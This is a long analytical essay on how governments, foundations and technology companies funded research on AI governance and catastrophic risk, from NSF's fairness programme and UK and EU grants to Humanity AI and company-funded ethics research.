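NSF and Amazon each planned to put about $10 million into the fairness programme over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). Amazon had no say in which proposals won. NSF (2021) announced 11 projects on subjects such as hiring, court proceedings, medical models and biased image recognition. NSF (2022) announced 13 more, worth up to $9.5 million, on subjects such as speech recognition, graduate admissions and risk scores in juvenile justice. Judging by their titles and summaries, none of these 24 projects was about catastrophic risk.

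The British programme on trustworthy autonomous systems came closer. UKRI put £33 million into research on software and robots that act with limited human control and that people have good reason to trust. According to King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub*, a central hub received £11.7 million and seven research groups received £3 million each. One group, led from the University of Edinburgh, worked on governance and regulation. Its £3 million, roughly $4 million, was more than the Future of Life Institute gave to policy and strategy in its first two competitions combined.

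A British council was therefore willing to pay for research on governing AI, and to spend enough to transform the finances of a group like Dafoe's. But the programme was for systems that companies were starting to deploy in areas such as health and transport. Some of the results may help with more powerful systems, since a regulator that can't assign responsibility for a delivery robot is unlikely to manage it for a more capable system. Researchers didn't have to study what would happen if such systems became as consequential as the Industrial Revolution, and nothing in the programme's description suggests that they were expected to.

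The programme also shows how a new subject could get onto a council's list. It grew out of a "Big Ideas" initiative at UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council, and King's College London describes it as community-led, so researchers could help create the call they would later answer. That works for a subject with many established professors, but the governance of transformative AI had very few before 2023.

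In the European Union, three projects on the ethics of technology, SIENNA, SHERPA and PANELFIT, had about €10 million between them, according to The Ethics Blog (2019). SIENNA's share was €4.0 million over three and a half years, according to CORDIS's *Stakeholder-informed ethics for new technologies with high socio-economic and human rights impact*. Only part of that was for AI, because SIENNA covered human genomics and human enhancement as well as interactions between people and machines.

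SHERPA was wholly about AI and big data. Its 11 partners planned case studies, interviews and a large online survey on ethics and human rights, according to CORDIS. They also planned to set out options for regulation, such as terms of reference for a regulator. This was governance research in the ordinary sense, but like the Edinburgh group's work, it started from technology that already existed.

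All this was a small part of what governments spent on AI. More than 1,200 EU projects that studied or used AI have received over €1.7 billion since 2014, according to the European Research Executive Agency's *Why AI matters*. The three ethics projects received about 0.6% of that, though the comparison is loose because the larger total covers years well past 2022. Researchers who wanted public money to study AI's effects were competing for a small share of the budget, and transformative AI was a marginal topic within that share.

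### What the grant records show

Web searches of public grant records for terms such as "existential risk" and "artificial general intelligence" turn up only a few relevant awards from before 2023, none of which mainly funded research on governing transformative AI.

- The European Research Council gave Nick Bostrom €2 million in 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *€2 million for research into decisions on catastrophic threats* (2015), for a project in which machine intelligence was one of three case studies.
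- The same council chose a project on existential risk from its 2021 call. The researchers were to study how communities in Greenland, Vietnam and Colombia cope with collapsing ecosystems, according to CORDIS's *Opening the debate on existential risk to empirical enquiry*.
- The Austrian Science Fund gave the philosopher Jonathan Knutzen €162,080 for two years' work on human extinction and the meaning of life, from September 2020, according to FWF's *Meaning in Life and the Future of Humanity*.

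Keyword searches are an unreliable way to find relevant grants. Bostrom's award is the most relevant of the three, yet its project summary on CORDIS contains neither search phrase. It refers instead to "catastrophic" consequences and the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from a risky action until they understand it better. A search for "existential risk" returns a project unrelated to AI. These searches may also have missed similar work described in the language of arms control or technology policy.

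The records also omit unsuccessful proposals, so they don't show whether a council that made no award on transformative AI rejected good proposals or received none. The remedies differ, because changing how reviewers score proposals would not help if nobody applies.

In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky wrote that interested government funders faced "heavy constraints". This is fairly weak evidence, because he didn't name the funders or describe the constraints, and he was arguing that the cause was neglected. He also wrote that AI and machine learning, as fields, gave researchers little incentive to engage with these risks, which suggests a different explanation. If he was right, councils would have received few proposals whatever their procedures were.

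No good estimate exists of how much public money reached the field indirectly. In *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, McAleese guessed that academia contributed about $1 million a year to AI safety research from sources outside effective altruism's funds. His range runs from $220,000 to $64 million, mainly because the total depends on how much related work by academics outside effective altruism one counts. He chose a figure near the low end because he thought that funders such as Open Philanthropy supported most of the well-known academic groups in AI safety. The estimate isn't specific to governance, whose share could be tiny.

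McAleese's estimate of $1 million a year for all of academia is fragile. In 2022 UKRI announced £117 million for centres that would train at least 500 doctoral students in AI, with responsible and trustworthy AI among the priorities. That is at most £234,000 per student, or about £58,500 a year over a four-year doctorate. If 14 of the 500 had chosen topics that McAleese would count, their cost would have roughly equalled his estimate. A search of grant lists would not have found those students, because the grants went to the training centres.

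### The first exceptions

On 27 February 2023, NSF opened a $20 million programme on "safe learning-enabled systems", meaning systems with parts that learn from data. Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. NSF planned about nine awards a year for two years, with up to $1.5 million for the largest projects. The call was for technical research, but some of it was close to the concerns Karnofsky had in 2016. For example, NSF hoped to prevent systems from "competently achieving unintended objectives".

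NSF barely changed its procedure. Reviewers applied the usual two criteria, plus some about safety, and NSF still aimed to decide within six months. Open Philanthropy could watch the review and read anonymous comments but had no vote, and its staff couldn't take part in any proposal. In 2015 Open Philanthropy had gained a seat for Amodei on the Future of Life Institute's panel, but this time it had its influence earlier, by helping to create a call for proposals that safety researchers could answer.

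The programme opened after "a year of negotiation", according to *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, so the talks must have begun around February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. The public interest that followed the release may have made the programme easier to approve, but it can't have started the talks. They seem more likely to have come from patient work by people outside the agency and a donor's offer to pay a quarter of the cost.

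Governance researchers gained almost nothing from it. Every applicant had to define safety mathematically or in terms of measurable results, and show how to test a system against that definition. The treaty project could not have met these conditions, just as it could not have met those of the fairness programme. NSF later announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, all technical. Several were about robots, self-driving cars or power grids, and one, at Harvard, had the long-term safety of generative AI in its title.

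Even so, the programme easily filled its first round under much the same review process, which suggests that reviewers' dislike of speculative work was not the main reason councils had stayed out. Technical safety fit within computer science, and researchers could connect it to existing machines. Governance research on transformative AI still had neither advantage, and no donor had negotiated a call for it.

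The British government instead announced £100 million on 24 April 2023 for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. According to McAleese, the taskforce was to work on communication about AI risk, international coordination and regulation. The sum, about $125 million, was roughly three times Todd's estimate of the funding for the whole field of AI risk in 2019, though a government body has many costs besides research.

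Ministers decided that the subject was urgent and, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, set up their own body rather than distribute the money through a research council's competition. Political attention is the obvious explanation. The difficulties that the treaty project faced remained, but the government didn't have to deal with them.

The council system joined in once ministers had acted. In May 2024 Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, offered £8.5 million in research grants, according to the UK government's *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*. UKRI helped run the scheme. The scheme's leader was Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre whose bid the European Research Council had turned down about a decade earlier.

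Procedure had changed very little by then, so the new money is better explained by influential people wanting the work done (a donor in the American case and ministers in the British one). These are only two cases, and in neither did an ordinary review panel consider a proposal on governing transformative AI, so they can't show how one would have fared. By 2025 and 2026, public funders were openly backing work on advanced AI. Examples include a European Research Council project described in CORDIS's *Pioneering safety mechanisms for artificial general intelligence*, the £15 million fund in the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and an NSF-funded survey of public attitudes to human extinction, ORI's *The End of the World*.

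## Why established foundations chose present-day harms

Applicants to a research council have to find a call that fits, but a private foundation can start a programme on any subject its trustees will accept. Between 2017 and 2022, several large American foundations began to fund research and campaigning on AI problems such as biased algorithms, surveillance and disinformation. None of their main AI programmes named catastrophic risk as an aim. Their choice is more puzzling than the councils' absence, especially since, in the 1991 case that Muehlhauser cited as a precedent, two such foundations paid for research on another danger that could have killed millions of people.

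### The precedent of 1991

Carnegie Corporation of New York and the MacArthur Foundation had supported research on nuclear weapons for years by the time the Soviet Union began to break up. Carnegie wanted to fill gaps in knowledge about nuclear policy and revive the academic study of international security, according to Carnegie Corporation (2012). MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, between 1984 and 1989. The last was worth $5 million over five years, according to Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013).

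In 1991 a Harvard team led by Ashton Carter, with Carnegie's support, studied how the Soviet Union could lose control of its 27,000 nuclear weapons if it broke up. On 13 November, Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin had to withdraw a proposal to help the Soviets secure and dismantle weapons, largely because it looked like foreign aid and the White House did little to support it. Six days later, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Carter together with Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar. Carter repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast on 21 November. Nunn later recalled, in remarks that Open Philanthropy quotes, that Carter's report had "an astounding effect". Several senators who had opposed the first proposal changed their minds, and the Senate passed a similar one that month by 86 votes to 8.

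Soskis was less sure how much credit the foundations deserved. Nunn had worried about the weapons since meeting Mikhail Gorbachev in Moscow that August, and the two senators' staff were already working on a similar scheme. Soviet experts had also come to Washington to ask for help. Soskis thought Nunn might have got a bill through without the Harvard study, but almost certainly not as quickly, and speed mattered because the Soviet state was collapsing. He also couldn't tell whether the universities would have paid for some of the research themselves.

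In 1989, nobody at MacArthur could have promised that a grant to Brookings would help produce a law responding to the collapse of the Soviet Union. The foundations paid people to become experts on a dangerous technology, and those experts were ready when politicians needed them. Muehlhauser hoped for much the same from research on AI governance. But nuclear weapons had already destroyed two cities, while transformative AI was still a forecast. The precedent therefore shows that foundations would fund work on a catastrophe without knowing when the work would be useful, but not that they would do so for a technology that didn't exist yet.

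### The $27 million fund of 2017

In January 2017, a group of donors announced the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) gives each donor's contribution:

- $10 million from Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn.
- $10 million from Omidyar Network, the philanthropic investment firm of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, and his wife, Pam.
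- $5 million from the Knight Foundation, which mostly supports journalism, the arts and American cities.
- $1 million from the Hewlett Foundation.
- $1 million from the investor Jim Pallotta.

This was almost certainly the "$27 million centre" at MIT that Farquhar left out of his estimates. It was actually a fund for many organisations, with MIT and Harvard as the main recipients. Two technology founders gave almost three-quarters of the money, and the two conventional foundations, Knight and Hewlett, gave only $6 million.

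The donors wanted lawyers, philosophers, social scientists and religious leaders to help shape AI alongside engineers. They were concerned about algorithms that already influenced which news people saw, whether they got a loan and how courts treated them. The first grants, worth $7.6 million, went to nine organisations, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M to projects*. MIT and Harvard received $5.9 million of that money to work on the quality of information in the media, criminal justice and self-driving vehicles. Among the other recipients, the AI Now research group in New York planned to study bias, data collection and health care, and Data & Society the human labour hidden inside supposedly intelligent systems.

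None of the fund's nine grants in that round was for work on catastrophic risk. Its best opportunity to support such work was its grant to Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, whose remit included long-term AI safety. That grant was for research on interpretability, which is how well people can understand a system's decisions. A European data protection law that was about to take effect had made the subject urgent.

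The Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative explains in *The Ethics + Governance of Artificial Intelligence Initiative* that it chose three "near-term arenas" because it expected to have the most impact there. By 2022 it had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees, according to an evaluation published by the Knight Foundation (2022). That is about eight times what the Future of Life Institute gave to policy and strategy in its first two competitions.

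The evaluation lists Luminate, which the Omidyar Group founded, among the donors but not Omidyar Network. Luminate's contribution was therefore probably the same $10 million under another name, so counting the two as separate sources would be a mistake.

### Ford, MacArthur and their partners

Ford came to AI through its work on the internet. In January 2021 its technology programme had an annual budget of $14 million and 118 grantees, according to Ford Foundation's *Technology & Society* (2021). It also had a three-year, $50 million fund to train and employ "public interest technologists", who bring technical skills to charities and governments. The programme covered broadband access, privacy, online speech and competition as well as algorithmic bias, so only part of the budget was for AI.

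MacArthur's first statement on AI, *Understanding the Public Interest Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Sears, 2017), listed bias, accountability, civil rights, and "security and safety considerations" among the problems that needed philanthropic money. Eric Sears, who ran this work at MacArthur, also joined the first board of the Partnership on AI, where companies and nonprofits were to develop good practice together. By June 2022 the emphasis had narrowed. The goal in MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* was to "advance equity and justice", and the foundation gave priority to groups led by or serving marginalised communities. It reserved limited support for early-stage technologies that might affect society broadly. This could have included transformative AI, but only for work on civil and human rights.

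Several foundations backed both Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, computer scientists who had shown that facial recognition tools made more mistakes with women and with some races. Gebru started the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 with $3.7 million from MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller, the Kapor Center and George Soros's Open Society Foundations, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Seek to Advance A.I. for Good* (2023). Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League received at least $1.9 million from Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller, Sloan and Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

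A foundation can make a grant that its published strategy doesn't mention, so none of this rules out a small award for work on advanced AI. But a researcher who wanted to study AI treaties would have found no programme to approach at Ford or MacArthur, and MacArthur made its technology grants by invitation only.

### The foundations' reasons

Before 2023 the foundations explained what they wanted to fund but said little about what they were leaving out, so their reasons for passing over catastrophic risk must partly be inferred.

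Established foundations favored work that fit their missions. Ford exists to reduce inequality, and MacArthur saw behind new technology "an old story about power and how it operates". Both asked who gains from a technology and who suffers, a question that is of little use for studying a disaster that would kill everybody. Their missions could still have included some research on governing transformative AI, because totalitarian rule, one of Dafoe's four catastrophes, would also be a disaster for human rights.

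Foundations could also point to harm that had already happened. *Putting the Public Interest in Front of Technology*, a Stanford Social Innovation Review article on Ford's programme, cites algorithms that recommended less pain medication for Black patients and surveillance programmes that tracked undocumented immigrants. Researchers can measure such harms, and the people affected can describe them to a foundation's trustees.

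The grantees also had results to show. Amazon, IBM and other companies pulled back from facial recognition in 2020 after Gebru and Buolamwini's research, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Ford Foundation credited a coalition of civil rights groups and technologists with helping to persuade Google to ban advertisements for predatory payday loans, and several cities and states to ban facial recognition. Ford was presumably choosing its best examples, and other campaigners contributed to these changes. Still, a group studying AI treaties in 2021 had no comparable results. It could show that officials had read its papers, but there was no treaty yet that its work could have improved.

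Established foundations also valued links with communities. Rockefeller supported Black in AI, a network of 5,000 people in more than 50 countries, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR*. MacArthur wanted to support grassroots organising. The groups working on catastrophic risk had no comparable public following. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff describe these groups' movement as elite-led and unusually focused on technical problems, in contrast to mass movements such as those on climate change and animal welfare. A foundation that wanted to give ordinary people more power over technology would have had trouble finding a suitable grantee among the catastrophic-risk groups.

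Finally, some foundation staff distrusted the forecasts. Sears treated warnings of existential risk as one of several "ideological positions" in the industry in *Navigating the Rise of Advanced AI with Governance*, an essay written after the European Union agreed its AI Act in December 2023. ChatGPT had made such warnings common by then, so the essay is only indirect evidence of what he thought earlier. Campos and Schiff point out that some of the predicted harms lie in the future, so nobody can study them or get much feedback on whether a strategy is working. Unease about effective altruism may have added to the distrust.

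I would give the most weight to missions and results, because the foundations stressed both before the public argument about extinction began.

 

### The argument about distraction

Some of the foundations' grantees thought talk of superhuman AI was itself harmful. At her institute's launch, Gebru argued that people had come to see AI as "both inevitable and beyond our control" and that it needed to come "back down to earth", according to DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute*.

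The fuller argument is that time and money are limited, and human extinction may draw more attention than a wrongly refused loan because it is more dramatic, even if the evidence for it is much weaker. Talk of extinction can also shift blame from a company that has released a faulty product to a machine that nobody has built. It suits the companies too, because a product that might end the world sounds impressive, and its makers can present themselves as the only people who understand it well enough to help. Sears similarly noted that some of the people giving these warnings were building the technology and hoped to profit from it.

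Musk helped fund OpenAI, and Tallinn had invested in DeepMind. These financial ties are a good reason to check their claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. Gebru's worry about inevitability also applies poorly to governance research. Dafoe asked how states might verify limits on AI or take control of its development, and those questions only make sense if people can still choose what happens.

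Others reply that the two kinds of work need not compete. Campos and Schiff list many concerns both communities may share, including privacy, manipulation, lost jobs and independent auditing. An auditor with a legal right to examine a company's models could test whether they show racial bias and whether they help people build weapons. The American executive order of October 2023 covered civil rights, workers, safety and national security, and Sears welcomed it as progress on the concerns his grantees had raised.

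Within a single foundation, though, work on present-day harms and work on transformative AI do compete for money. A $500,000 grant for research on AI treaties would have taken nearly 4% of Ford's annual technology budget, and some other group would have gone without. The reply that they don't compete is more convincing for philanthropy as a whole, because Tallinn's money would probably not have gone to the Algorithmic Justice League if he had stopped worrying about extinction.

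The events of 2023 offer a rough test of whether warnings of extinction draw philanthropic money away from present-day harms. The warnings got far more publicity that year than before, and ten foundations responded to the wider interest in AI by pledging more than $200 million for other problems. They might have pledged even more without the warnings, and grants are a poor measure of what legislators spend their time on. But if the warnings did divert money, the effect was too small to stop philanthropic funding for work on present-day harms from growing.

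### MacArthur's exit from nuclear weapons

While the foundations were building their AI programmes, MacArthur was leaving nuclear security, where it had helped produce the Nunn-Lugar programme. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater write in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that MacArthur told its grantees in February 2021 that it would stop making nuclear grants in 2023. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* dates the first announcement to late 2020.

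This was a large loss because the MacArthur Foundation, by its own estimate, had supplied about 45% of the philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. According to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, it had given $460 million to nuclear security over three decades, another $100 million from 2015 to 2020, and $30 million in its final three years of nuclear funding.

An outside evaluation in 2020 helps explain MacArthur's decision. It found that the grantees had done a lot to reduce nuclear risk by developing credible policies and keeping governments talking. But MacArthur had set two more ambitious goals: a stronger international system for controlling nuclear weapons by 2025, and a negotiated agreement on the materials used to make them by 2030. The evaluators saw no "line of sight" to either goal.

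The grant to Brookings in 1989 would have failed the same test, since nobody could have foreseen how it would lead to the Nunn-Lugar programme. Research on transformative AI would have done even worse, because its supporters couldn't say when the technology would arrive or which policies would help. A foundation that judged its programmes this way had good reason to prefer a campaign against facial recognition, because it could count the cities that had passed a ban.

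MacArthur had set time limits on all four of its "Big Bets", so its exit from nuclear work does not prove that foundations in general were losing interest in catastrophe. The bets on Nigeria, criminal justice and climate change were due to end too, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur’s Big Bets*. Carnegie and the Ploughshares Fund continued to support nuclear work. Inside Philanthropy also reported that the number of funders in the field seemed to be rising, although peace and security received less than 1% of all foundation giving. The subject had long been a minority interest, and it was now losing one of its largest supporters.

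### What changed when the money grew

If the foundations had ignored catastrophic risk only because their AI budgets were small, they should have begun to fund work on it as their budgets grew. They have made two large joint commitments since 2022, and the subjects they chose can be compared with those of the 2017 fund.

| Announced | Amount | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | $27m | Media and information; criminal justice; self-driving vehicles |
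| November 2023 | more than $200m | Democracy and rights; innovation in the public interest; workers; transparency and accountability; international rules |
| October 2025 | $500m over five years | Democracy; education; humanities and culture; labour and the economy; security |

The ten foundations that made the 2023 announcement alongside Vice President Kamala Harris included Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla, Omidyar Network and Open Society. Some of the $200 million may not have been new, since Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* describes much of the work to be supported as ongoing and built on years of investment.

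The funders' statements differed slightly in how far ahead they looked. Ford's president, Darren Walker, spoke of justice and the "uneven social impacts of AI". Open Society Foundations' *Open Society and Other Funders Launch New Initiative* mentioned future harms, but its examples were economic upheaval and lost jobs. Omidyar Network came closest to Open Philanthropy's concerns. In its *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), an Omidyar executive hoped to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms". The funders' shared priority on international rules could have covered work on extreme harms, but the projects listed under it dealt with policy frameworks, discrimination and a voice for civil society.

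Six of the ten joined Humanity AI, the 2025 coalition, along with four new members, including the Mellon Foundation, a major supporter of the arts. Security was one of its five subjects, but the examples in the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* are driverless cars and automated credit decisions, not catastrophic risks.

The coalition's first pooled grants, in May 2026, followed the same pattern. They totalled $8 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. The largest was $3 million for a project to involve communities in decisions about AI, starting with discussions in public libraries. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, among them DAIR, AI Now and a group that protects students' rights. The recipient closest to Dafoe's agenda was probably the Council on Foreign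 Relations, a think tank that planned to analyse AI issues facing the United States and the world. None of the grants was specifically for catastrophic risk.

Humanity AI's commitment averages $100 million a year, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023. The foundations could have added a modest programme on catastrophic risk without cutting anything they already supported. Their priorities therefore explain their earlier choices much better than small budgets do.

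MacArthur has moved somewhat closer to the subject. The current version of MacArthur Foundation's *Technology in the Public Interest* describes a programme that now concentrates on evaluating and auditing AI and holding its makers accountable, and lists safety and security among the programme's concerns. In February 2026 the foundation announced $10 million in grants to support Humanity AI's aims. MacArthur Foundation's *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People* lists $2 million for AI Now's work on national security and $1 million for New America, a Washington think tank, to hold international discussions and study AI and geopolitics. Those two grants may well pay for some research that Dafoe would have considered relevant, though MacArthur presents them as part of an effort to give people more say over AI.

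## Company money for AI policy research

Technology companies had more money than the foundations and knew the technology better. Before 2023 they paid for policy research by giving to universities, funding membership bodies and hiring researchers. The gifts and membership bodies mostly supported work on problems such as bias and privacy, as the foundations did. Most of the companies' spending on research into governing transformative AI went to their own staff, so outside researchers had little funding to apply for.

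### Facebook's gift to Munich

In January 2019 Facebook promised $7.5 million over five years for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. This was more than two and a half times what the Future of Life Institute's first two competitions gave to policy and strategy. *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute* (Quiñonero Candela, 2019) lists safety, privacy, fairness and transparency among the subjects the institute was to study, but does not list catastrophic risk.

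Formally, the university set the research questions. The institute's director, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, would choose them with an advisory board from universities, civil society and industry, and Facebook would offer "an industry perspective" on research proposals. Lütge defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He had assurances in writing that he could spend the money on any research he liked, and no Facebook employee would sit on the board. He planned to hire doctoral students and postdocs on temporary contracts rather than permanent professors, so the institute would be under less pressure to please Facebook to get another grant. That reduces the pressure on the institute, but researchers on temporary contracts soon need another job, and Facebook is a likely employer.

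Outsiders had trouble checking these assurances. When a member of the Bavarian parliament asked the state government what the contract said, the science ministry replied that it did not have the text. It said Facebook could have no influence on the research, but it was relying on what the university had told it (Bayerischer Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019*, 2019).

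AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) describes Facebook's gift to the institute as unconditional. But Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen, reported in *Der Tagesspiegel* that the university needed Facebook's written approval to appoint a different director. A company with that power can keep a director it trusts, so it has less need to interfere in individual projects. Nothing suggests that Facebook ever used this power, and some of the institute's first projects were on regulation.

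Virginia Dignum, who researches AI ethics at Delft, warned universities about "ethics washing", in which companies try to hold off regulation by claiming to act ethically. She did not know enough about Munich to accuse it of this. Lütge agreed that companies sometimes fund academic guidance for that purpose, though he believed Facebook was willing to accept government oversight. He saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation by funding research that made algorithms fairer or safer.

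### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

Amazon had much less contact with the researchers it funded through NSF's fairness programme. Under the programme's 2019 call, Amazon could not join or observe the review, or read the proposals. NSF would give it summary figures, such as the number of proposals, and then the winners' names and budgets. The winners had to publish their results promptly and release their code for anyone to use, but they could hold back some data and software while they applied for patents.

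In return, Amazon could require reports, phone calls and site visits, and it received a free licence to use any invention from the projects. NSF received the same licence. It also told researchers not to give Amazon confidential information.

These rules protected researchers well if they found something Amazon disliked, but did less to widen the range of questions they could study. The call said the projects would "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems" and suggested work such as measuring fairness and detecting bias in running systems. A researcher could have proposed a method for showing that hiring software was biased, but a lawyer who wanted to study whether governments should ban such software would have struggled to fit the call.

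AIwire (2019) reported the objection that Amazon and other companies might gain too much influence over fairness guidelines in which they had a stake. NSF saw the companies' involvement as an advantage, arguing in *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI* that companies could apply the results quickly if researchers framed their questions around real data and systems.

The fairness call may have been so technical because of NSF's preferences rather than Amazon's. NSF's 2023 programme on safe systems was just as technical, and its outside funder, Open Philanthropy, had no products to protect. NSF may have wanted computer science research from both programmes, although its social science directorate helped to issue the fairness call.

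The programme was fairly open about its funding, since researchers had to acknowledge Amazon in their publications. But the grant budgets on NSF's website leave out Amazon's share, according to NSF's *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*. The two funders planned to give about the same amount, so anyone who added up those budgets would miss roughly half the money.

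### The Partnership on AI

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Apple joined within months, and the Partnership counts it as a founder. The first co-chairs were Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, which Google owned, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, according to Conn (2016). The companies wanted to agree on good practice and improve public understanding of AI.

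The founders shared control with other organisations, at least formally. Six people from nonprofits joined the board in 2017, according to Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and nonprofits eventually made up more than half of the 100 or so partners. The money came from companies' membership dues and foundation grants. The Partnership planned to publish its research under an open licence, so no member would own the results. eWeek's *Google, Facebook, Other Tech Giants Form AI Partnership* reported that the founders would not use the Partnership to lobby governments, "for the moment at least".

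The Partnership on AI included safety among its subjects from the start. When Data & Society (2017) joined, it published a list of the Partnership's seven themes, the first of which was "Safety-critical AI". In 2019 the Partnership's researchers released SafeLife, a set of simple game worlds for testing whether an AI system damages its surroundings while completing a task. A year later the Partnership launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI had caused harm or nearly done so. Both could help people manage more powerful systems. A regulator, for example, would want to know which kinds of failure recur. But neither dealt with races between countries or with who should control the most advanced AI.

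In October 2020 the human rights group Access Now left the Partnership on AI after about a year. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role was shrinking. Access Now had not seen the Partnership change its member companies' attitudes or get them to consult outside groups regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it, according to VentureBeat.

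The disagreement over a ban was predictable, because Access Now had said on joining that ethical principles were only a first step towards binding safeguards, and a body that includes both rights groups and the companies selling a product will rarely agree to prohibit it. The complaint about the companies' attitudes is more serious, because improving their practice was one of the Partnership's main purposes. But this complaint is one member's account, and many other nonprofits stayed.

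### Research inside the companies

Google promised an ethics board when it bought DeepMind in 2014. The board first met in early 2016, but more than a year later the public still did not know who was on it, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017).

In October 2017 DeepMind opened a separate and more public unit, DeepMind Ethics & Society, to research the effects of AI and fund outside work on them. The unit had eight staff, a number DeepMind hoped to triple within a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google's DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017). DeepMind (2017) named Nick Bostrom as one of the unit's outside advisers, which gave it a link to research on catastrophic risk.

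Even a small unit like this was large compared with the field. Farquhar assumed that each company researcher cost $300,000 a year. At that rate, eight people would cost $2.4 million a year, slightly more than he expected everyone to spend on AI strategy in 2017. His figure was for technical researchers and their computing, so it is probably too high for ethicists. The unit also worked on many topics other than advanced AI.

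Elon Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million while it was a nonprofit (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). That was nearly four times his earlier gift to the Future of Life Institute for research grants. He left OpenAI in February 2018, citing a conflict with Tesla's work on AI, and OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary the next year. Musk later sued, claiming that its leaders had enriched themselves by straying from its nonprofit mission. A jury rejected his case in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

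Musk's $38 million supported the whole laboratory, so probably little of it paid for policy research. If he had instead spent it on more competitions like those of 2015 and 2018, and a third had again gone to policy and strategy, those subjects would have received about $12.5 million, nearly six times Farquhar's forecast for strategy spending in 2017.

OpenAI built a policy team, and some of its work was close to Dafoe's agenda. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition could push AI companies to spend too little on safety. They looked for conditions that would lead rivals to cooperate instead, such as greater trust or a larger shared loss if something went wrong. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had paid The Anh Han to study a similar problem.

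Brundage then led *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), with dozens of co-authors from companies, universities and nonprofits. It proposed ways for outsiders to check what AI developers said about their systems, including independent audits, rewards for people who find safety problems, and more precise records of how much computing power large projects use. Such records could one day help countries check one another's compliance with a treaty.

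These papers show that company researchers could publish on uncomfortable subjects, including their employer's incentives. But the employer chose which researchers to hire and could usually decide what they published. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) cites a Reuters report that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff before writing on certain topics. Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. A university researcher with an NSF grant had much stronger protection.

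### What the Grey Hoodie Project measured

Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla compared technology companies with tobacco companies, which had paid for academic research partly to cast doubt on the link between smoking and cancer. To see how widely technology companies funded academics, they searched the websites and CVs of research faculty in four leading computer science departments, at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They looked for grants or awards from any of 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Amazon and OpenAI.

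They established the funding of about two-thirds of the professors who had published on AI ethics, and found that 58% of these had received company money at some point. The last column below gives the share for the whole ethics group if none of the remaining professors had received company money, and then if all of them had.

| Professors | Company money | None listed | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
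|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% to 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% to 74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% to 71% |

Company money was therefore common in these departments, even by the lowest count. But professors who wrote about ethics were no more likely to have it than others who worked on AI, so the figures are not evidence that companies were singling out ethics researchers.

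Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs at the companies and company funding during graduate study or postdoctoral work. On that measure, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had a tie. This is a very broad test, since a summer internship years earlier would be enough. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

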